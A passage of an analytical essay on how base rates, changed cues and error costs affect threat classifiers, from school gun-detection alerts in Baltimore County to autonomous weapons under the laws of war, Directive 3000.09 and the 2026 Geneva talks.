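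Time also limits the second stage, which in this example would take more than 700 hours of work for every million riders, at one minute per rider checked. In a school, two minutes is a short time to review a false alarm over a bag of crisps, but a very long delay if someone has started shooting. Sending principals unconfirmed alerts gives a school earlier warning of a real attack, but it also lets people act on the first stage alone, as happened at Kenwood.

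Baltimore County's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 initial flags would lead to about 400 alerts to the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99 percent of the alerts as false, but Matthews points out that some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Reviewers who see so few real guns may become too quick to dismiss one, as people did in the baggage-search experiments.

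### The case for accepting many false alarms

Vendors and officials argue that most false alarms do little harm. Parker and Pryce, of The Baltimore Sun, report the argument that metal detectors raise false alarms too, and that a person checks the result before anyone acts. The formula for the best threshold supports this up to a point. If an alert has a 1 percent chance of being a real gun, acting on it is worthwhile when a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would object to that ratio if acting means looking at a picture, but it is much harder to accept if acting means 99 armed confrontations with harmless teenagers for every gun.

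The price can also look modest. Baltimore County's contract costs $2.6 million over three years, so if preventing a death is worth $10 million, the software would pay for itself by preventing one every 11 or 12 years. Supporters can add that visible security may deter people from bringing weapons, a benefit that alarm counts don't measure. But this calculation leaves out the harm false alarms do to people. Allen is in therapy, according to The Baltimore Banner, and he told WMAR-2 News that he now sometimes stays inside after practice until his lift arrives.

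False alarms are worth tolerating only if the system catches real threats. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. No court has ruled on these claims.

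A Baltimore County council member said officials had shown him cases where Omnilert helped "prevent bad outcomes", The Baltimore Banner reported. In his statement, he did not describe the cases or say how many there were. The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, so it should be able to publish how many showed a real gun, how many showed a replica and how many led to an armed response.

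## Rules for approving, monitoring and withdrawing a classifier

Armed forces follow rules about whom they may attack and which weapons they may adopt. Most of these rules are older than machine classifiers, and none mentions base rates, cues or cost ratios. A rule can still help if following it properly would reveal a change in any of the three.

### The duty to verify and the benefit of the doubt

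Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but international lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every country.

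Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the duty is one of effort, so a commander who did everything practicable and was still wrong has not broken it. The duty also lasts until the attack begins. Britain's military manual tells commanders to keep reviewing their target lists, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals add that a place on an approved list is not enough without current intelligence. Officers who checked every site this way might catch an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike.

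Countries disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, says that even slight doubt calls for more information. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful.

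Norway's standard is the easiest to apply to the running example. A vehicle that scores 3 would meet the standard on the busy road, where it is 86 percent likely to be a threat, but fall far short on the quiet one, where the probability is 5.2 percent. The benefit of the doubt therefore depends in principle on the base rate, but someone has to work out the probability. A soldier who goes only by what he sees has the same evidence on both roads and may feel equally sure.

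The duty to verify also covers changed cues, because a commander must consider how reliable the information is. But the rule provides no way to determine whether late braking means the same thing at a new post as it did at the last one. A change in the consequences of a mistake matters only under some readings of the rule. A fixed standard such as Norway's stays the same whatever those consequences are, while Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that the required certainty should depend on what is at stake.

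### When the machine picks the individual target

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object in the weapon's path is that target. An autonomous weapon takes over some of these tasks, and how many depends on its design.

Before using a Harpy drone, people decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The drone then circles over an area until it finds a matching signal and dives at its source. The signal also makes the object a target, so the drone has little left to interpret.

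Sari's second example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target in camera images. The operator normally assigns each weapon a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air defences and artillery, ranks what it finds and chooses a target. It relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant facts, and a change of landscape can make those features a less reliable guide to the facts.

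The ICRC argues that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, so the user would have to judge every strike that might follow when activating it. Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the specific object under attack, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found one. If people had to do all the verifying, every such weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. Sari concludes that a machine may do some or even all of the verifying if it does it well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. But if people could feasibly do it more reliably, other things being equal, the law requires their involvement.

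Sari is right about the timing, but his conclusion relies heavily on the machine's confidence score. He suggests that a weapon applies the benefit of the doubt when it holds fire below a set level of confidence. A weapon built on the Air Force's overconfident missile recognition program could have exceeded a high threshold and still attacked the wrong objects. The ICRC also wants limits on the area and duration of each use. Those limits are valuable under either legal theory because they reduce how much conditions can change after activation.

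The rule of proportionality raises the same timing problem, since nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders before knowing where the target is. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which is slow. It can make the judgment itself, which nearly everyone agrees current systems can't do. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it much less useful. The last option is a form of abstention, and it requires the weapon to detect signs of civilians, which it may also do less well in a new place.

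### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Under Article 36 of the protocol, a country that develops or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Moving an existing weapon to another country does not by itself restart this review.

*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), written by the law professor Charles Trumbull for the Lieber Institute, describes a hypothetical drone that correctly identifies 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Suppose a batch of these drones searches a battlefield with 20 armoured vehicles and five buses. On average, they would attack about 20 armoured vehicles and half a bus. In a town behind the front with two armoured vehicles and 50 buses, they would attack about two armoured vehicles and five buses. A review based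 only on the two error rates would reach the same result for both places.

Trumbull suggests using the drone only at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. Keeping away from schools reduces the number of buses the drone meets, which raises the base rate of real targets. Flying at night doesn't change the error rate, but it makes a mistake less harmful because the buses are probably empty. That assumption would need rechecking in a city where buses carried evacuees after dark.

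In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military targets governs how people use weapons, and so can't justify a blanket ban on existing autonomous weapons. If he is right, approving a weapon in general settles little about its use in a particular town, and someone would have to approve that use as well.

The US Department of Defense comes closest to requiring this in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and for further testing after the system changes. It also requires a new senior review when the weapon or its planned use changes substantially. These requirements would catch many cue shifts. They would also often catch changes in the consequences of errors, because those often accompany a change of mission. But if a road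 grows quieter while the same weapon does the same job there, that might not count as a substantial change.

Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. A Patriot battery would probably be exempt, although Patriot is the clearest case of harm from a changed base rate. According to Just Security, it is also unclear where software that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit.

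An operator's targeting decision can become outdated before even a semi-autonomous weapon reaches its target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether those tanks still belong to the group the operator selected.

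The White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in October at the latest. The update was still pending on 24 July 2026, so the 2023 wording described here may not last. The Pentagon also wants faster approvals in at least one area. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Faster approval has some merit, because a classifier that spends years in approval may be out of date when it arrives, but it also leaves less time for testing in the places where soldiers will use the weapon.

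### Protected emblems as a test case

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and deliberately attacking them is a war crime. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that these emblems appear to be absent from the training data of military models, or that the models treat them as background. Outsiders can't inspect the data, so this is an informed suspicion. The article is more certain that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

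An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss a model's tendency to treat marked ambulances as targets. If a test set of 10,000 vehicles included ten marked ambulances, a model that recommended attacking all ten would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Legal reviewers would find the error only if they asked about ambulances. A new senior review might also miss it, because the flaw has been there from the start and just does more harm where aid workers are common.

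Aid workers can also resemble soldiers. They travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and secure compounds, and talk regularly to armed groups to avoid being attacked. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that software trained to look for car bombs may have contributed to two strikes on civilians who had been loading water jugs into cars, in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know how those targets were chosen. If so, the software applied a cue from one war in another.

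The article proposes a pass-or-fail test in which a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. As with other rare errors, 299 varied cases without a failure would support an error rate below 1 percent. The article also proposes that regional commanders sign a statement before deployment that the system has been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. This second proposal would help more when a system moves between deployment contexts, because many organisations use their own logos, which no standard test would include.

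Neither would solve everything. A thermal camera may not show a painted cross, however good the software is. Enemies may also misuse emblems, which would make them weaker evidence of harmlessness, but according to the article, such crimes don't remove the duty to protect civilians. The ICRC is exploring a new kind of emblem for use with autonomous weapons, but existing proposals face major technical difficulties.

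### Who should make the final decision?

Some people think better tests don't address the main problem. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. As Sari summarises the ICRC's reasoning, a person's status depends on context and values that a general target profile can't capture. Status can also change in seconds. It becomes unlawful to attack a fighter who surrenders or falls unconscious, and the signs of either are often slight.

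A ban doesn't depend on anyone estimating a base rate or noticing a cue shift, and it would remove the uses in which cues are least stable. But it would not cover Trumbull's drone, which targets vehicles and kills children by mistake, or a system like Lavender, in which, according to Israeli officers, a person approves each name.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would instead let AI inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but never make them. In August 2009, he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

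Ramos uses his story to argue for human judgment, which is unusual because humans made every judgment in it. He accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, if the intercepts had made everyone expect the enemy. Ramos argues that ground combat requires inferring intentions, which he thinks machines can't do however much data they have. Classifiers' weak results in unfamiliar places support his caution, but they don't show that the limit is permanent.

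Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or open ocean, and Lewis names air defence and underwater warfare as settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. Fewer objects make recognition easier, but an uncluttered setting can still have a very low base rate of threats, and the Patriot and *Vincennes* errors both happened in air defence.

In a 2018 study for CNA, a US research organisation, Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a helicopter crew, believing it was preventing an attack, fired on a convoy of women and children. Lewis concluded that a human decision at the moment of firing is a weak safeguard by itself, and that safeguards are needed throughout the process, from planning and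 policy to testing.

From 2009, planners in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan more often used intelligence and surveillance to establish what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation. In detection terms, they measured the local harmless curve. Lewis's analysis of the available data suggests that such changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Of the approaches discussed here, this one deals most directly with cue shift, and it works for both soldiers and software. However, it can prevent only the casualties caused by misidentification, so if those were half of the total, even perfect identification would not have prevented the rest.

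Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 shared Lewis's doubts about the final decision, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to consider each autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop a strike on an obvious ambulance, but it would do little to prevent an error that only new information could reveal, such as targeting a militant through a phone that now belongs to his brother.

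### Could machines do better than frightened soldiers?

Wood sees autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare. At a checkpoint, the strongest argument for this view is that a missed car bomb may do less harm, destroying only a robot, rather than that robots detect threats better. After four ignored warnings on the quiet road, shooting a driver makes sense only if a miss is more than about 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would argue that it is if the bomb would destroy only a robot. The robot could instead let the car come closer and gather better evidence.

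This is a good argument for keeping soldiers away from approaching cars but a weaker one for letting software decide, because a person operating the robot from a safe distance could be just as patient. Autonomy helps only if the connection fails, events move too fast for the operator, or the software classifies threats more accurately. Patience also stops being an advantage when the bomb threatens a market or barracks behind the robot.

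Critics can also point to the inherited fear and identical copies described earlier, and ARI adds that enemies can corrupt training data or design inputs to fool a model. Supporters can answer that soldiers also share flaws, as the Afghan reports suggest, and that engineers can at least retest a program after correcting it.

No published trial has compared soldiers and an autonomous classifier on the same checkpoint traffic, so the claim that machines would kill fewer civilians there is unproven, though plausible for some designs. Lewis suggests starting with easier missions and environments, where civilian casualties are less likely. That would produce evidence, but an army would still need to repeat the tests before moving the weapon to a harder environment.

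### Measures for a move to a new setting

The measures below would deal with the gaps more directly. Those marked as proposals appear in none of the US military rules described above.

| Measure | Status | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for a stated context | Partly in force, through the US directive's new senior review | New terrain, targets or missions | A base rate that falls while the system stays put |
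| Written cost ratio with a named owner | Proposal | A harsher response to the same alarm | Unfamiliar cues |
| Silent trial on local traffic | Proposal | False alarms from unfamiliar harmless behaviour | Missed attackers |
| Log of harmless encounters as well as shootings | Proposal | A falling predictive value, if guards check the alarms | Attackers who pass as harmless |
| Limits that trigger withdrawal | Partly in force, for single engagements | A sudden change in alarms or confirmed threats | Rare errors |
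| Independent investigation | Proposal for military AI | Causes that many errors share | Errors that nobody reports |

An approval could include the base rate and cost ratio it is based on. With its threshold at 2.10, the classifier in the running example does more good than harm only where at least one vehicle in 27 is a threat, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 111 times as bad as a false alarm, one in about 2,900 is enough. With these figures in the approval, a unit could tell when it needed a new one. ARI proposes a similar standard document for procurement, called a model card, that lists a system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses.

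Naming an owner for the cost ratio matters most when orders change. If guards who used to search flagged cars start firing on them, the owner has to set a new threshold or explain why the old one still holds. Officers may resist, because a written ratio could embarrass them in court or in the press, and some would pick a ratio that justified the threshold they already had. Even then, investigators could examine the decision and question its owner.

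In a silent trial, the classifier runs while the guards follow their usual procedure without seeing its alarms. Testing it against a strict standard can take about two months of traffic. The trial measures false alarms before they can hurt anyone, but it provides little information about attackers, so evaluators would have to add mock attacks. Someone also needs to decide beforehand what happens if the classifier seems to detect a real bomb.

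Logs make it possible to set a limit on daily alarms above which the classifier is withdrawn. On the quiet road, a post passed by 500 vehicles a day would average about nine alarms a day, and the number would exceed 20 by chance only about once in five years. After the cue shift in which local drivers brake late, the average would rise to about 68, so a limit of 20 would probably stop the system on the first day.

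A limit on the number of alarms would miss some changes, such as a move from the busy road to the quiet one, where a unit's alarms would fall from about 31 a day to nine and the drop could be mistaken for an improvement. The unit would expect about three-quarters of its alarms to be real. If they were, nine searches in a row without a threat would be almost impossible, so a limit based on searches would also work within about a day. Only repeated mock attacks or good intelligence could expose attackers who had learned to brake early.

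The US directive already contains a narrower limit, which requires a weapon to stop or request further input if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its operators intended. This limit applies to each engagement separately, so a weapon could comply every time even as its predictive value fell sharply. At present, withdrawal often depends on the people nearby, as when operators in Somalia disconnected Maven. Any limit also needs a fallback, or a unit under attack will be tempted to ignore it.

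Investigators need to know whether software played a part. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting algorithms are involved in harm to civilians, even if the algorithms were only advisory. Outside investigators can also help, as in Baltimore County, where the inspector general looked beyond the false alarm to the overlooked cancellation, a fault the school system can fix.

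### The Geneva decision of November 2026

International rules may eventually require some of these measures. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The countries did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

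The 128 member countries could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 countries that want binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United Nations had hoped to have a treaty by the end of 2026.

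The experts already have a draft from June 2026. It requires countries to use autonomous weapons in accordance with the laws of war, under human judgment and control that suit the context, and says this need not mean constant direct control. Sari points out that the draft doesn't specify which tasks a machine may perform or how human involvement should vary. Several delegations also found suitable human control too vague a standard.

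The draft leaves out systems whose users choose the specific target or group of targets. Software that only recommends targets would therefore probably fall outside the rules, although it has been used in many of the disputed strikes of recent years. The experts will also have to decide what evidence a country must have before it sends an approved weapon somewhere new.
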